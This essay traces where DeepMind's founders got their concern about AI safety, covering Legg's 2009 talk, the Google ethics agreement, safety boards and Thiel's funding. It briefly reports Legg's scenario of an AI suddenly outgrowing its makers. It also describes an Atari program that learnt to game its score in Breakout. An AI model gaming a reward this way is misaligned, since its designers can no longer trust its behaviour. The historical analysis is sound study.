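The investment also seems inconsistent with Tallinn's earlier position. In 2018 he said that he supported almost only non-profit organisations, because anything that aims at both profit and the good of the world has to trade one against the other. Perhaps he applied this rule to gifts but not to investments, or made an exception for people he trusted. In November 2023, after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive and then had to take him back, Tallinn questioned whether companies could rely on such governance arrangements to keep them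 to their principles.

By then Tallinn had put more than $100m into more than a hundred start-ups in the hope of steering AI towards safety, and Semafor had reported in a headline that he thought he had failed. He has since looked more to governments and public agreements than to investments. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. In October 2025 he signed a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public supported it. Either measure, if it worked, would hold back companies he had helped to fund, which is some evidence that he is sincere about his motives.

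He seems to have lost the calm he described in 2015. In a 2026 interview with the podcast Manifold, he described a future in which AI needs no help from people and finds them too slow, and he compared people's position to that of species humans have driven extinct.

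## Where DeepMind's concern with AI safety came from

Tallinn has said that he got his fear of AGI from Yudkowsky's essays. DeepMind's three founders have been less open about where they got theirs, and each seems to have become concerned in a different way. Legg warned an audience in London about superhuman machines nine months before the 2010 Summit, using a term he had almost certainly taken from the Singularity Institute. Hassabis talked about the danger with Legg before either of them went to San Francisco. Suleyman, who has no known tie to the Institute, pressed hardest for rules that would bind Google.

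The Summit or its organisers could have given DeepMind a safety framing, a way of presenting advanced AI as a possible danger to humanity that its builders must take into account in their designs. They could also have given it binding rules, such as a contract that limits how an owner can use the technology, or a research practice, meaning what the scientists work on, what they publish and whom they hire. A company can have any of these without the others. Its founders might talk about the risk of extinction, for example, without signing any agreement that restricts how the technology is used.

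### Three tests for a borrowed idea

An idea probably passed from one group to another if the second group had it only after the two came into contact, if it has features peculiar to the first group, and if records show a channel between them, such as a letter or a meeting. Teachers reason like this when they suspect a pupil of copying. Identical spelling mistakes are suspicious unless the suspect handed in his paper first, and more so if the pupils sat side by side. Identical correct answers are weak evidence because both pupils may have known the material.

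In tracing DeepMind's concern with AI safety, the distinctive features of that concern matter most. People worried about machines turning on their makers long before the Institute existed, and films have drawn on that fear for decades, so a founder who says only that AI might be dangerous could have got the idea anywhere. Dates also matter, because they separate the influence of the August 2010 Summit in San Francisco from that of the Institute behind it. If a founder learnt to worry from something Yudkowsky wrote years earlier, the credit belongs to the Institute rather than the Summit.

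### Legg's Halloween talk

Legg had raised the question of danger by June 2008, when the University of Lugano accepted his doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (Legg, 2008). The thesis is mostly about the mathematics of ideal agents, but Legg promised in the abstract to consider the "big picture implications" of superintelligent machines, and he titled the last section of his final chapter "Is building intelligent machines a good idea?" The section takes up only about three of the 148 pages before the appendices, though a doctoral student had little to gain from his examiners by including it.

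In his acknowledgements, Legg thanked Hutter, his mother, a reading group and his colleagues at a Swiss AI institute, and said the Swiss National Science Foundation had paid for the research. He named nobody from the Singularity Institute. Acknowledgements don't list everything an author has read, so Yudkowsky could still have influenced him. But the Singularity Institute's $10,000 prize cannot have prompted his interest in AI safety, because he won it only after completing the doctorate.

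On 31 October 2009, Legg gave a talk at Birkbeck College in London with the same title as his thesis. The host was Humanity+ UK, the group that saw Tallinn's slides of the express train about eighteen months later. David Wood, who chaired the meeting, announced the talk in *Machine super intelligence* (Wood, 2009) and included Legg's outline. Legg ended the outline by asking whether building a superintelligent machine was a good idea. About 50 people came (Wood, 2009, *Halloween nightmare scenario, early 2020's*), and Legg showed them 43 slides, the last of which described what he called the Halloween Scenario.

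Legg started from three assumptions about the early 2020s. Desktop computers would run at a petaflop, or 10^15 calculations a second. AI researchers would have powerful algorithms that explained and reproduced deep belief networks. Neuroscientists would understand fairly well how the brain learns from reward. Legg had asked several neuroscientists whether they would understand this before 2020, and they typically said they would well before then and already had a decent outline. He concluded that many groups would be building AGI modeled on the brain, and that some would get promising results and then time on the best supercomputers, which would by then run at an exaflop, or 10^18 calculations a second.

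The danger came from the thousandfold gap in power between the desktop computer and the supercomputer. A program that needed a year to learn something on the desktop would need about nine hours on the supercomputer, provided it could use all the extra power. Researchers who had worked for years with a program slightly less clever than a person could move it to the supercomputer one evening and find something much cleverer the next morning. Legg's final point was that by the early 2020s there would be "no practical theory of Friendly AI".

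Legg complained that a theory of "Friendly AI" was missing, so he must have known the Institute's work or learnt the term from people who did. Yudkowsky used the capitalised word "Friendly" in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* to mean a benevolence built into a machine's design, which is narrower than the everyday sense. Someone worried about AI in general would have had no reason to complain that such a theory was missing. Some of the explanation in Wood's report may be Wood's own, since he was keen enough on the subject to end by asking for a speaker on Friendly AI, but the line about the missing theory appears to come from the slide.

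The date rules out the 2010 Summit as the source, but the Institute remains a likely one. It is still unclear how the Institute's ideas reached Legg. Hagey claims that Yudkowsky first inspired one of DeepMind's founders to imagine superintelligence. She presumably means Legg, the only one of the three with early links to the Institute. But Yudkowsky at first wanted to hasten the singularity, so someone he inspired early enough could have adopted that ambition years before hearing his warnings. In that case, Yudkowsky helped create the desire to build AGI that led to DeepMind, which is a larger effect than passing on a worry and presumably one he welcomes less now.

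A weaker source suggests that Legg was never a full member of Yudkowsky's circle. In *Interview with Shane Legg*, an undated conversation that survives on a wiki, Despres asked him about the extropians, an older movement of technological optimists that shared members with the singularity's enthusiasts. Legg said that he didn't know much about them, and that he did not know about a "singularity" but expected things to "get really crazy" some time after human-level AGI. The interview dates from 2008 or later, because he mentioned his thesis, and probably from before he had any firm plan for DeepMind, because he thought he might end up applying machine learning to finance. Even then he said that he would like to make a significant contribution to AI safety, though the problem was so tricky that he was "not expecting much".

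### What Legg wanted to do about the danger

In 2011 a LessWrong user emailed AI researchers a list of questions about risk, and Legg's replies are his fullest statement on the subject from DeepMind's early years. He ranked AI as the greatest danger of the century, with an engineered pathogen a close second. Asked how likely human extinction was if people built AI badly, he said that it depended on the period, because dying out within a year of human-level AI was very different from dying out within a million years. For the shorter period he guessed perhaps 5 per cent or perhaps 50, and added that nobody had a good estimate. These figures apply only if AI is built badly, so they do not show how likely he thought a disaster was overall.

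Yudkowsky would have objected to little of this so far. But the list also included the question of whether researchers should work out how to make AI provably friendly before trying to build AGI, and Legg saw this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Researchers did not agree on what intelligence was or how an AGI would work, so they could hardly make one safe. He thought they could usefully consider some theoretical issues, but that abstract analysis would remain very shaky until they had a concrete idea of the machine.

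A reader on LessWrong objected that researchers could study a range of designs, verify that all of them are safe, and then explore only within that range. Engineers similarly keep the load on a bridge well below the known strength of its steel. The objection is sound where people understand the material, but nobody in 2011 had comparable data on minds.

Legg's position has a serious problem of its own. If researchers can learn to make AGI safe only when they have nearly built it, they have to do most of the safety work when they have the least time. At Birkbeck, he had described this situation as a nightmare. A reader of Wood's post had noticed the problem straight away, and commented that creating Friendly AI could probably only happen after people understood AGI, "possibly too late".

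Shortly before he started DeepMind, Legg had described an arrangement that might make the last stretch longer. He imagined a parent organisation that would back several promising AGI teams, drop those that made no progress and take on new ones. Meanwhile, it would develop general ideas about safety. Once a team began to make serious progress, the organisation would focus on making that team's design as safe as possible.

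The plan depends on the organisation noticing serious progress while there is still time to act on it, and on being far enough ahead of everyone else to slow down. Legg had some reason for hope about the first. He told the LessWrong user that the people who built a human-level AGI would probably be the ones to scale it well beyond human ability, at least at first, and that the machine would start to improve itself only later. While people were doing the scaling, they could stop it. He was more worried about rivals, and feared that secret panic among large companies or governments might start an arms race.

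Legg took the Institute's problem and vocabulary, but not its method. The Institute wanted a theory of safe design first, whereas he wanted to start building and work on safety as the design took shape. This difference suggests that DeepMind's way of working did not come from the Institute.

### Safety inside the company

DeepMind's job interviews are the clearest sign that Legg brought the subject of AI safety into the company. TIME reported that he often talked to applicants about how soon AGI could arrive and what risks it could pose, partly to see how they reacted. Lila Ibrahim, then DeepMind's chief operating officer, told the magazine that her conversations with him had made her worry about her children's future.

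Ibrahim is still worried. In 2023 she signed the Center for AI Safety's statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Fortune (2026) quoted her as saying that it would still "be irresponsible of us not to talk about existential risk". Asked for the odds, she said only that they were not zero. She has named Legg as the person who worried her, which he did while hiring her, so her case is a better example of how the concern passed from one person to another than anything known about the founders.

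Such an interview also affects who joins. Some applicants who find talk of extinction absurd will presumably work elsewhere, while those who find it interesting or frightening may be keener to come. Over several years, a company could fill up with people who take the danger seriously, even if nobody changes their mind after arriving.

It is harder to tell what the researchers did differently as a result. In his 2011 replies, Legg, DeepMind's chief scientist, said he would think AGI was getting close when a machine could learn a really wide range of games from what it perceived and carry its understanding over from one game to another. DeepMind then worked towards the first part of this milestone by training programs to play Atari games. That work makes sense whether a founder thought safety research needed a real machine to study or simply wanted to build AGI.

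The Atari work shows why a safety researcher might care about the method. Hodson describes a program that learnt the game Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of blocks. Using only the score, without being taught any tactics, it discovered that sending the ball behind the wall raised the score quickly. Outside a game, this way of learning could be harmful, because a program that learns only from a score will not learn to avoid anything its designers forgot to penalise. Hodson also points out that real life seldom offers a single score that everybody accepts. A program scored on an oil company's share price would learn very different behaviour from one scored on the amount of carbon dioxide in the air.

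By 2019, DeepMind's programs had begun to learn their goals from human feedback. This could plausibly make a machine safer if people can recognise good behaviour more easily than they can define it. But Hodson discusses it as a way to get programs to work at all where there is no ready-made score. It probably served both purposes. The method came out of experiments with existing programs, as Legg would have preferred, and bears little resemblance to a theory of Friendly AI.

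DeepMind was also cautious about publishing. Some researchers complained to Hodson that they needed several layers of approval to submit a paper. He reports that the company did not want to scare the public with the prospect of AGI. Layers of approval could serve that purpose or keep dangerous methods secret, so the procedure alone does not show that anyone was thinking about safety.

### Hassabis and the single project

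According to Mallaby, Hassabis and Legg bonded over AI risk at a lecture in 2009. The Halloween talk is an obvious candidate, since it took place that year very near University College London, where both men worked. Nobody has shown that Hassabis attended, and Legg may have given other lectures on the subject. Whichever lecture it was, the two men were discussing the danger the year before the Summit, so Hassabis did not first hear about it there.

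Hassabis and Legg may have already shared the concern when they bonded over it, or one may have persuaded the other. Mallaby's account fits either, but only Legg has a record of raising the subject before 2009. If Hassabis learnt anything of the Institute's thinking, he probably got it second-hand from Legg, who had already removed the parts he disagreed with.

Unlike the Institute, DeepMind did not lead with the danger of AI, and Hassabis said little about it in public at the time. The company's mission was to "solve intelligence" and then use it to solve everything else, and Hodson says this had not changed by 2019. A mission framed around safety would have needed a condition, such as solving intelligence without killing anyone. But a slogan is too short for every qualification, and a founder looking for money in 2010 had enough trouble getting people to take AGI seriously without also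 telling them that it might be fatal.

Mallaby writes, in a passage quoted in *Book Review*, that Hassabis was "never part of the Singularity crowd" but shared its assumption that a "singleton" offered the best chance of safe AI. Bostrom had used the word for a world order with a single decision-maker at the top. Mallaby means something closer to a single leading project, which would have time to test its AI because no rival was close behind. Suppose a laboratory needs six months to test a promising AGI. If its nearest rival is two years behind, it can finish the tests and still be eighteen months ahead. If the rival is only three months behind, the laboratory would lose its lead by finishing the tests, so it may skip some of them, and the rival can reason the same way.

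The argument has two weaknesses. If a project has no competitors, nobody outside it knows enough to notice its mistakes. It also stays without competitors only as long as nobody else can afford to start another project. Hassabis expected to lead the project himself, and the first weakness mattered less to people who trusted its leader.

Hassabis may have got the idea from the Institute, which also hoped to build a safe AGI itself, but he could have reached it independently. The word "singleton" is Mallaby's, and the pictures that Hassabis apparently had in mind came from elsewhere. He imagined elite scientists working together in a secluded research centre, a mixture of the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb, and the space station in *Ender's Game*, a novel about a boy who trains there to defend humanity against aliens. Both are so widely known that he needn't have learned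 of them through the Institute. A gifted and ambitious founder could also easily conclude, without any theory, that the world would be safest if the best scientists all worked for him.

The similarity is therefore much weaker evidence of borrowing than Legg's use of "Friendly AI". Yudkowsky does not seem to regard Hassabis as a follower either. He has written that Hassabis understands the problem better than many people but does not quite share his view of it. Yudkowsky also wrote that he thinks more highly of Legg, but that Legg did not seem to be in charge.

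### The agreement with Google

DeepMind's founders first tried to turn their concern into binding rules when they sold the company. Hodson reported in 2019 that DeepMind and Google had signed an Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior barristers in London, in the year before the sale. Under the agreement, if DeepMind ever created AGI, an Ethics Board would control the core technology, and Google could not take control of it alone.

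One person familiar with the deal told Hodson that the agreement was legally solid. Another said all three founders sat on the board. Neither company had made the board's membership public. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the contract, but told him that "ethics oversight and governance has been a priority for us from the earliest days".

If Hodson's sources were right, the terms were unusual. A company that buys another normally expects to own whatever the other makes, but Google was paying hundreds of millions of dollars for a laboratory whose most valuable possible product it might not control. But the board protected the founders' power as well as the public, because all three had seats on it. Hassabis had always wanted DeepMind to stay independent and in London, so he would have had good reason to ask for such a clause even if he had thought AGI harmless.

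The contract also needed a way to decide when AGI existed, since nothing passed to the board before then. Legg's measure of intelligence would not have settled the question, because it has no threshold at which a program counts as an AGI. If Google's managers preferred to call each new system a useful product and DeepMind's founders disagreed, the result could have been a legal dispute.

According to *Book Review*, Suleyman was the most eager of DeepMind's leaders to get Google to accept an ethics and safety board. This counts against the Summit as the source of the rules, because nobody has shown that Suleyman attended it, and the reviewer describes his worries as medium to large. In his own book, for instance, he warned that a jobs recession would ruin tax receipts. Someone with that sort of worry could argue for outside control of AI as easily as someone who feared extinction. Tallinn,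 who did fear extinction, was a director while DeepMind was negotiating and may well have supported the terms, but the accounts of the negotiation do not mention him.

Safety does not seem to have decided who bought the company. *Book Review* says Hassabis chose Google mainly because it could credibly promise enough computing power. Musk, who also wanted to buy DeepMind, said he would safeguard it for humanity, and accounts conflict on which offer would have left the founders more autonomy. The founders seem to have wanted a buyer for the computing power and to have required that any buyer accept a safety board.

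### Boards with outsiders and boards without power

In 2015 DeepMind held a meeting of a safety board at SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. It is unclear whether this was the Ethics Board in the contract or a separate body, but Musk and Reid Hoffman, a co-founder of LinkedIn, took part from outside the company. DeepMind's leaders had wanted outside scrutiny, and at the meeting their guests heard the company's plans.

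Mallaby writes that DeepMind had invited Musk and Hoffman in good faith, and that they "used what they had heard to double-cross" Hassabis by helping to start OpenAI. Hassabis was a main source for the book, and Musk would no doubt describe it differently. Musk had long said he was afraid of one large company controlling AI, and someone with that fear could hear Google's laboratory explain its plans and honestly conclude that it needed a competitor. He was also still bitter about losing DeepMind to Google. Mallaby gives both motives, and Musk could have acted on both.

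DeepMind would have struggled to avoid the trouble at SpaceX whichever board members it chose. A safety board is useful only if it includes outsiders who understand the technology and have enough standing to resist its owners. In 2015 there were few such people, and they were often rich enough to start a laboratory themselves. DeepMind could have asked them to sign non-compete agreements, but someone as rich as Musk had little reason to accept one. Much of Hassabis's idea of safety depended on there being a single project, and the meeting helped to end that hope.

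Suleyman tried a different kind of board when he set up DeepMind's health division in 2016. The division handled hospital patients' records, and he appointed an Independent Review Panel of well-known people from health care and technology to watch over it. One member, Mike Bracken, resigned in December 2017 because he thought the panel was more for show than for oversight, according to several people who spoke to Hodson. He had asked for powers like those of a company's non-executive directors, and Suleyman reportedly scoffed. DeepMind said it had no recollection of this. The panel's chairman, Julian Huppert, thought its members had a more radical freedom than directors because no duty of confidentiality stopped them from speaking in public.

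Huppert was right that public criticism can hurt a company, but the panel could not stop anything. In November 2018 Google announced that its own new health division would absorb DeepMind's, and DeepMind gave its partner hospitals three days' notice. Suleyman had promised in 2016 that nobody would ever link the patients' data to Google accounts. DeepMind told Hodson that no contracts had yet moved to Google and that none would without the hospitals' consent. The promise was formally intact, but the hospitals were now dealing with a different company from the one they had chosen.

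The 2013 agreement did not protect the health division, because the division's work was not AGI. But the division's fate makes Suleyman's part in that agreement look more complicated. He wanted Google to accept limits on its power over DeepMind, but was apparently less enthusiastic when a member of his own panel asked for limits on DeepMind.

### Control after the sale

Mallaby also describes talks in which DeepMind's leaders asked Google for independent governance and failed to get it. If the Ethics Board had been as strong as Hodson's source believed, they would have had less need to ask. Perhaps the contract was weaker than the source thought, or perhaps it worked as written but covered only a technology that did not yet exist, leaving Google in charge of everything DeepMind did in the meantime. Hassabis was on poor terms with Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, around 2017, according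 to *Book Review*, and this probably made the talks harder.

In April 2023 Google merged DeepMind with Google Brain, its other main AI laboratory, to form Google DeepMind. There is no public sign that the agreement played any part in the merger. The merger put DeepMind's researchers in the same organisation as people the agreement had never covered, so it would have been difficult to say which technology the Ethics Board was supposed to control.

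Hodson thought in 2019 that Hassabis had another source of power over Google, the loyalty of his staff. Many of them felt closer to him than to the parent company, and Google had good reason to fear that they would leave if he did. Their loyalty may have protected DeepMind better than the contract did, but it depended on Hassabis staying in charge. In August 2026 he gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind. This removed much of that unwritten safeguard, but it is not evidence about what he believed in 2010, since founders step back for many reasons.

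Hassabis's 2026 statements on regulation are no better as a guide to his early views. They show that he was willing to discuss controls on his own industry in public, but they came sixteen years after the Summit and three years after Altman and Amodei, who ran two of his main competitors, signed the same statement on extinction as Ibrahim. By 2026 Amodei was putting the chance that things go "really, really badly" at 25 per cent, and Geoffrey Hinton put the chance of human extinction within three decades at 10 to 20 per cent, according to Fortune. A warning about superintelligence that used Yudkowsky's term came from a very small group of people in 2009, but in 2026 the head of an AI company could have picked up the same warning from his competitors.

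## Whether the Summit made the difference

Few people took AGI seriously in 2010, and many of those who did knew each other through one or two other people. In a group that small, a single acquaintance can connect a researcher in London with a billionaire in San Francisco. But people who share an unusual interest also tend to find each other eventually, so although Hassabis reached Thiel through the Summit, he might have reached him another way.

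### Acquaintances and conferences

The sociologist Mark Granovetter explained in *The Strength of Weak Ties* (1973) why acquaintances often bring opportunities that close friends cannot. Two people who share a close friend will probably meet, because each spends a lot of time with that friend. Close friends therefore form clusters in which everyone hears much the same news. If two clusters have only one link between them, it is almost always a weak one, since a close friendship would soon have led to other links. News from outside a cluster therefore arrives mostly through acquaintances. Granovetter also surveyed people in a Boston suburb who had found jobs through a contact. About 17 per cent said they had been seeing that contact at least twice a week, and 28 per cent said once a year or less.

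Hassabis found a co-founder through close ties and funding through weak ones. According to tianpan.co (2026), an unofficial summary of Mallaby's biography, Suleyman's best friend was Hassabis's younger brother, and Hassabis pitched the company to Suleyman over a game of poker. Such a close connection might persuade someone to spend years on an unlikely plan. But Suleyman was no better connected to Californian investors than Hassabis was, while Yudkowsky, whom Hassabis did not yet know, was much better connected to them.

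The theory works less well for the last step, from Yudkowsky to Thiel. Thiel had supported Yudkowsky's institute for years, and Yudkowsky's introduction was valuable because Thiel respected him. Acquaintances are good at passing on news, but an investor about to spend £1.4m usually wants the opinion of someone he trusts.

In 2008, Joseph Lampel and Alan Meyer, who study organisations, gave the name "field-configuring events" to gatherings that help to shape a new field. People from different organisations spend a few days together, settle on a vocabulary, learn who matters and gain contacts and reputations they can use elsewhere. The Summit did some of this for AGI, and Hassabis could introduce himself that weekend as one of its speakers. But Thiel can't have learned much from that, because the programme also included talks on parrots and regenerating mice, and he knew the organisers well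 enough to ask them directly what they thought of Hassabis.

In 2012 Hurricane Isaac forced the American Political Science Association to cancel its annual meeting just before it was due to begin. In *Lost in the Storm* (2018), Raquel Campos, Fernanda Leon and Ben McQuillin estimated that the cancellation made scholars about 16 per cent less likely to write papers with others who had planned to attend. Most of those collaborations therefore did not depend on the meeting. By that standard, DeepMind and Thiel had a good chance of finding each other without the Summit. But political scientists have many other conferences and often know each other already, while Hassabis was a stranger to Thiel and lived on another continent.

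### Selection and influence

People at one venue may think alike because they already agreed when they arrived, which is selection, or because they came to agree there, which is influence. Observing them only once can't show which happened. In a 1978 study of teenage friends, the sociologist Denise Kandel separated the two by questioning the same pupils at the beginning and end of a school year. She found that friends were alike, in their marijuana use for example, about equally because they had chosen similar friends and because they had grown more alike.

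In Thiel's case, the dates suggest selection. His hedge fund co-sponsored the first Summit in 2006, so he was interested before any Summit could have influenced him. Yudkowsky may still have influenced him earlier, since the Institute's director said at the time that Yudkowsky's work had impressed Thiel most. To distinguish selection from influence, one would need to know what Thiel thought about AI before he read or met Yudkowsky.

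The record is better for a much less important person, Zack Davis, a blogger who has published his correspondence with Cade Metz. In 2005, when he was seventeen, Davis wrote in his diary that dreams of a technological utopia were like religious stories of salvation but more plausible. Three years later he met Michael Vassar, the Institute's future president, at a gathering of blog readers after the San Jose Summit, which Davis had not attended. He already had some of the beliefs, and he found company around the conference. If he was typical, the Summit was better at bringing believers together than at making new ones, but one diary is not enough evidence that he was.

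### Whether anyone else would have paid

Mallaby told the Council on Foreign Relations that in 2010 "there was no plan B" and that nobody else was crazy enough to invest in an AI start-up. Hassabis gave a similar account in a talk at Stanford that McDowell (2026) published. He recalled taking DeepMind's plan to "solve intelligence" to some of Britain's few venture capitalists, and said that "people were quite confused". He did not name the investors or say whether he saw them before or after Thiel. They have little reason to come forward, since few investors want it known that they turned down a company that sold for hundreds of millions.

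Mallaby's claim is too strong. DeepMind's filings suggest that other people paid roughly £574,000 for shares around the time of the first round, so several people were willing to take the risk. But in 2010 DeepMind probably still needed someone to invest first. The others may have invested only because Founders Fund had, since small investors often wait for a large one to examine the company and agree a price.

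Small investors alone might not have given DeepMind enough money. Hassabis said at Stanford that the founders took no salary and that their first couple of million dollars was running out while their program kept losing 21–0 to the built-in opponent at Pong, the simplest of the Atari games. This went on for what felt like six months and may have been two, and he began to wonder whether they were ten or twenty years too early. If he remembers this correctly, a company with £600,000 instead of £2m could have closed before its program scored a point. But he may have merged two periods, because DeepMind started its much larger second round only ten months after the first and published its Atari results in December 2013.

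DeepMind also had difficulty finding a lead investor in later rounds. According to tianpan.co, Luke Nosek told the founders by phone in 2013 that his partners at Founders Fund no longer wanted to lead a Series C planned at $65m. Solina Chau of Horizons Ventures, who had met Hassabis the year before, became the main investor instead. Founders Fund contributed $9.2m, and the round raised less than half its target. If this account is right, Founders Fund was still investing, although other accounts of Thiel's refusal imply that it had stopped altogether.

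The summary should be read with some caution, since it also wrongly places the Singularity Summit at Thiel's mansion. It says the failed round left DeepMind in serious trouble, but the company had begun 2013 with £13.7m, enough for about two years at that year's rate of spending. Its explanation for the refusal, that the partners could not see a product, is more believable, and Mallaby gives the same one. That objection would have been at least as serious in 2010, when DeepMind had no staff and no results. *Book Review* adds that Hassabis later spent half his time trying to raise money in California and hated it.

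If the Institute had cancelled the 2010 Summit but otherwise carried on as before, the founders would probably still have reached Thiel within about a year. Legg would still have known the Institute's staff, and Yudkowsky could have recommended the founders to Thiel by email. If that had failed, they could have approached Thiel at the next Summit, in October 2011, where he spoke. Tallinn was looking for safety-conscious AGI start-ups by the spring of 2011 and might have helped, though his fund never put in more than a small fraction of what Thiel's did.

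If the Institute had never existed, Legg would have had no obvious route to Thiel, Thiel would have had one less reason to care about AGI, and Tallinn might still have been looking for something to do after Skype. The Institute was therefore much harder to replace than the 2010 Summit. The conference's later history also suggests this. Singularity University bought it in 2012, and Davis remarked to Metz that nobody had heard of the Singularity Summit since. The new owners may not be to blame, because by then AI companies could attract investors without a special conference.

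A year's delay might not have ruined DeepMind. Neural networks became fashionable after the ImageNet contest of late 2012, and a company that had survived until then could have looked for money in a friendlier market. But the Atari results came out only weeks before Google bought the company, so a DeepMind that was a year behind would have had to bargain without them. Hassabis's research was more likely than DeepMind to survive the loss of Thiel's money, since he said at Stanford that he would have found some way to work on AI even if the company had failed, "in academia or wherever".

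### Vicarious and the other speakers

Scott Phoenix and Dileep George founded Vicarious in California in 2010, also to build AGI. The World Economic Forum lists Phoenix as a former entrepreneur in residence at Founders Fund, a post in which a venture capital firm supports someone while he works out what company to start. George had been chief technology officer of Numenta, which based its software on theories of the brain.

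Vicarious's plan resembled the one in Hassabis's lecture. The Next Web (2012) reported that Vicarious was working on a vision system that imitated how the brain picks out objects, and that its founders saw this as a first step towards "generally intelligent machines". Hassabis also wanted to borrow methods from the brain and get from perception to thought, so an investor who liked one company's approach had good reason to listen to the other.

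| | DeepMind | Vicarious |
|---|---|---|
| Link to Founders Fund | Thiel, through Legg and Yudkowsky | Phoenix had worked there |
| First round | February 2011 | By early February 2011 |
| Lead investor | Founders Fund | Founders Fund |
| Second round | About £14.7m, December 2011 to March 2012 | $15m, August 2012 |
| Sold to | Google, 2014 | Another company in Google's group, 2022 |

Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, invested in Vicarious's first round, which the press had reported by 7 February 2011. DeepMind issued its shares to Founders Fund on 25 February, so the fund backed two brain-inspired AGI companies, Vicarious and DeepMind, at almost the same time. Moskovitz was a second rich American willing to fund such a company, which makes Mallaby's "no other person" hard to defend.

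Nothing connects Vicarious's first round with the Summit. Phoenix had already worked with people at Founders Fund, so he did not need a conference to meet them. His case suggests that the fund was willing to invest in AGI regardless of how founders came to its attention. Hassabis and Legg had no such connection, and the Summit, or the people who ran it, gave them another way to reach the fund.

The comparison is imperfect because the two investments may be connected. Hassabis pitched to Thiel in August 2010, and his arguments may have made the partners readier to back Vicarious. Or Phoenix may have been talking about brain-like AI at Founders Fund before Hassabis arrived. Yudkowsky may also have influenced both investments, if he first interested Thiel in AGI. Vicarious is therefore good evidence that AGI founders could raise money without the Summit, but no evidence that they could have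 raised it without the Institute's earlier effect on Thiel.

The funding of Vicarious also casts some doubt on the claim that Thiel gave up on DeepMind because AI had become too mainstream. His own firm, Founders Fund, was still investing in AI in August 2012, when it bought more of Vicarious, only months before the date the LessWrong *Book Review* gives for his loss of interest. He could instead have objected to DeepMind's price or decided he already owned enough of it.

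No other speaker from 2010 has a well-known story of raising money at the Summit. This is partly because most of them were academics and one was a professional sceptic. It may also be because biographies tend to cover people who succeeded, so if another speaker pitched to Thiel that weekend and failed, nobody had a reason to record it.

Goertzel is the most useful comparison. He also wanted to build AGI, and as the Institute's former director of research he was much closer to its circle than Hassabis was. Yet Thiel is not known to have invested in any of his companies. A good connection could get a founder a hearing, but Thiel still had to like the founder, the plan and the price.

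### Hagey's claim about OpenAI

Keach Hagey gives the tie between Thiel and Yudkowsky a much larger role. She argues that it launched the AI boom, first by getting DeepMind funded and then by helping to inspire OpenAI, through Thiel's conversations with Altman about DeepMind. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, made AI a mass product in late 2022.

Mallaby tells the founding of OpenAI mainly as a story about Musk. He told the Council on Foreign Relations that Musk met Hassabis because Thiel had funded them both, tried to buy DeepMind and failed, and needed a new plan by 2015. Altman then put the idea of a rival laboratory "in his ear". This fits well with Hagey's account, because Mallaby explains why Musk was willing to listen and Hagey suggests where Altman got the idea. If both are right, Musk and Altman came to care about DeepMind through Thiel.

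Even Google's interest may go back to Thiel. *Book Review* says that Musk bragged to Larry Page about his small stake in DeepMind, which brought the company to Google's attention. According to another account, Page heard about Hassabis from Geoffrey Hinton. Musk and Page later quarrelled about whether it would matter if machines replaced people. tianpan.co quotes Musk telling Hassabis that "the future of AI should not be controlled by Larry".

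Yudkowsky's tie to Thiel launched the boom only if four claims are all true: DeepMind needed the introduction to get Thiel's money, it needed the money to survive, OpenAI would not have existed without DeepMind, and the boom would not have happened without OpenAI. If each claim has a 70 per cent chance of being true and they are independent, the chance that all four are true is 24 per cent.

The last link is especially doubtful. Hinton's group in Toronto built the program that won the ImageNet contest, and researchers at Google invented the transformer, the type of neural network behind ChatGPT. Neither group is known to have owed anything to Thiel or the Institute. Thiel's backing was also no guarantee of success. Vicarious, which he also backed, had raised $138m by 2017, more than twice what DeepMind raised before its sale, and its later investors included Musk and Zuckerberg. But it did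 not start a boom, and when Google's parent company took it over in 2022, George and the rest of its research division went to DeepMind.

Hagey's defenders could answer that inventing a technique does not by itself start a boom. Google had the transformer for years without making a popular chatbot from it. According to the LessWrong *Book Review*, AI companies were fairly cautious about releasing new models until OpenAI rushed out ChatGPT. On this view, the boom depended on a rival willing to rush, and OpenAI became that rival because its founders did not want Google and DeepMind to win.

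Dated letters or emails could seriously weaken her claim. If they showed that Altman was planning an AI laboratory before he and Thiel discussed DeepMind, the conversations could not have given him the idea. The lawsuit between Musk and Altman has already made many of OpenAI's early emails public. In those that Mallaby describes, the founders discuss whether Google is virtuous and how to recruit Ilya Sutskever from it. These emails show that the founders saw Google as their rival, but not who first told Altman about DeepMind.

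### One source for AGI and AI safety

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres have a darker view of the same connections. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that the race to build AGI and the campaign to make it safe both grew out of overlapping movements, including transhumanism, belief in the singularity, Yudkowsky's rationalism and effective altruism. The science writer Adam Becker makes a related case against Silicon Valley's visions of the future in *More Everything Forever* (2025). Metz has been working on a book with a similar theme, which Davis described to him in August 2025 as the story of an internet ideology that had driven the people behind DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic.

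DeepMind's early history gives these critics good evidence. In 2011 Thiel was financing both an institute that warned about AGI and, through his fund, a company that wanted to build it. Tallinn was soon funding both as well. Mallaby said at his book launch that all the early AI laboratories, not only DeepMind, began with people saying "we mustn't destroy humanity".

Metz told Davis that he could recognise what people were going to do from their "proximity to that ideology". This may well be true, but it does not show that the ideology changed anyone. People who already wanted to build AGI would also have gathered around the one group that took the idea seriously, so their proximity would predict their behaviour equally well. To show influence, the critics need examples of people whose plans changed after they met the movement. Tallinn is one, but Hassabis is not. At Stanford, he traced his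 interest in AI to science fiction, *Gödel, Escher, Bach* and biographies of Turing and Feynman that he read as a teenager.

Davis also objected to the argument's comparison between the singularity and religion. If people in Silicon Valley wanted a technological faith, he wrote, Kurzweil offered a much better one, which promised immortality, yet Yudkowsky had far more effect. Davis thought this was because Yudkowsky's ideas about reasoning and probability seemed credible to people who already knew science and technology. The critics could accept all of this, since a set of beliefs that appeals to engineers can still be an ideology, and it may spread further among people with money.

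Thiel's later opinions are harder to reconcile with the idea of a single source. Gizmodo reports a recorded lecture in which he said the Antichrist of the twenty-first century would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science, "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. He had once been the largest donor to Yudkowsky's institute. If he never shared its fear of AGI, he funded AGI and AI safety for different reasons, and his gifts are weak evidence of a common belief.

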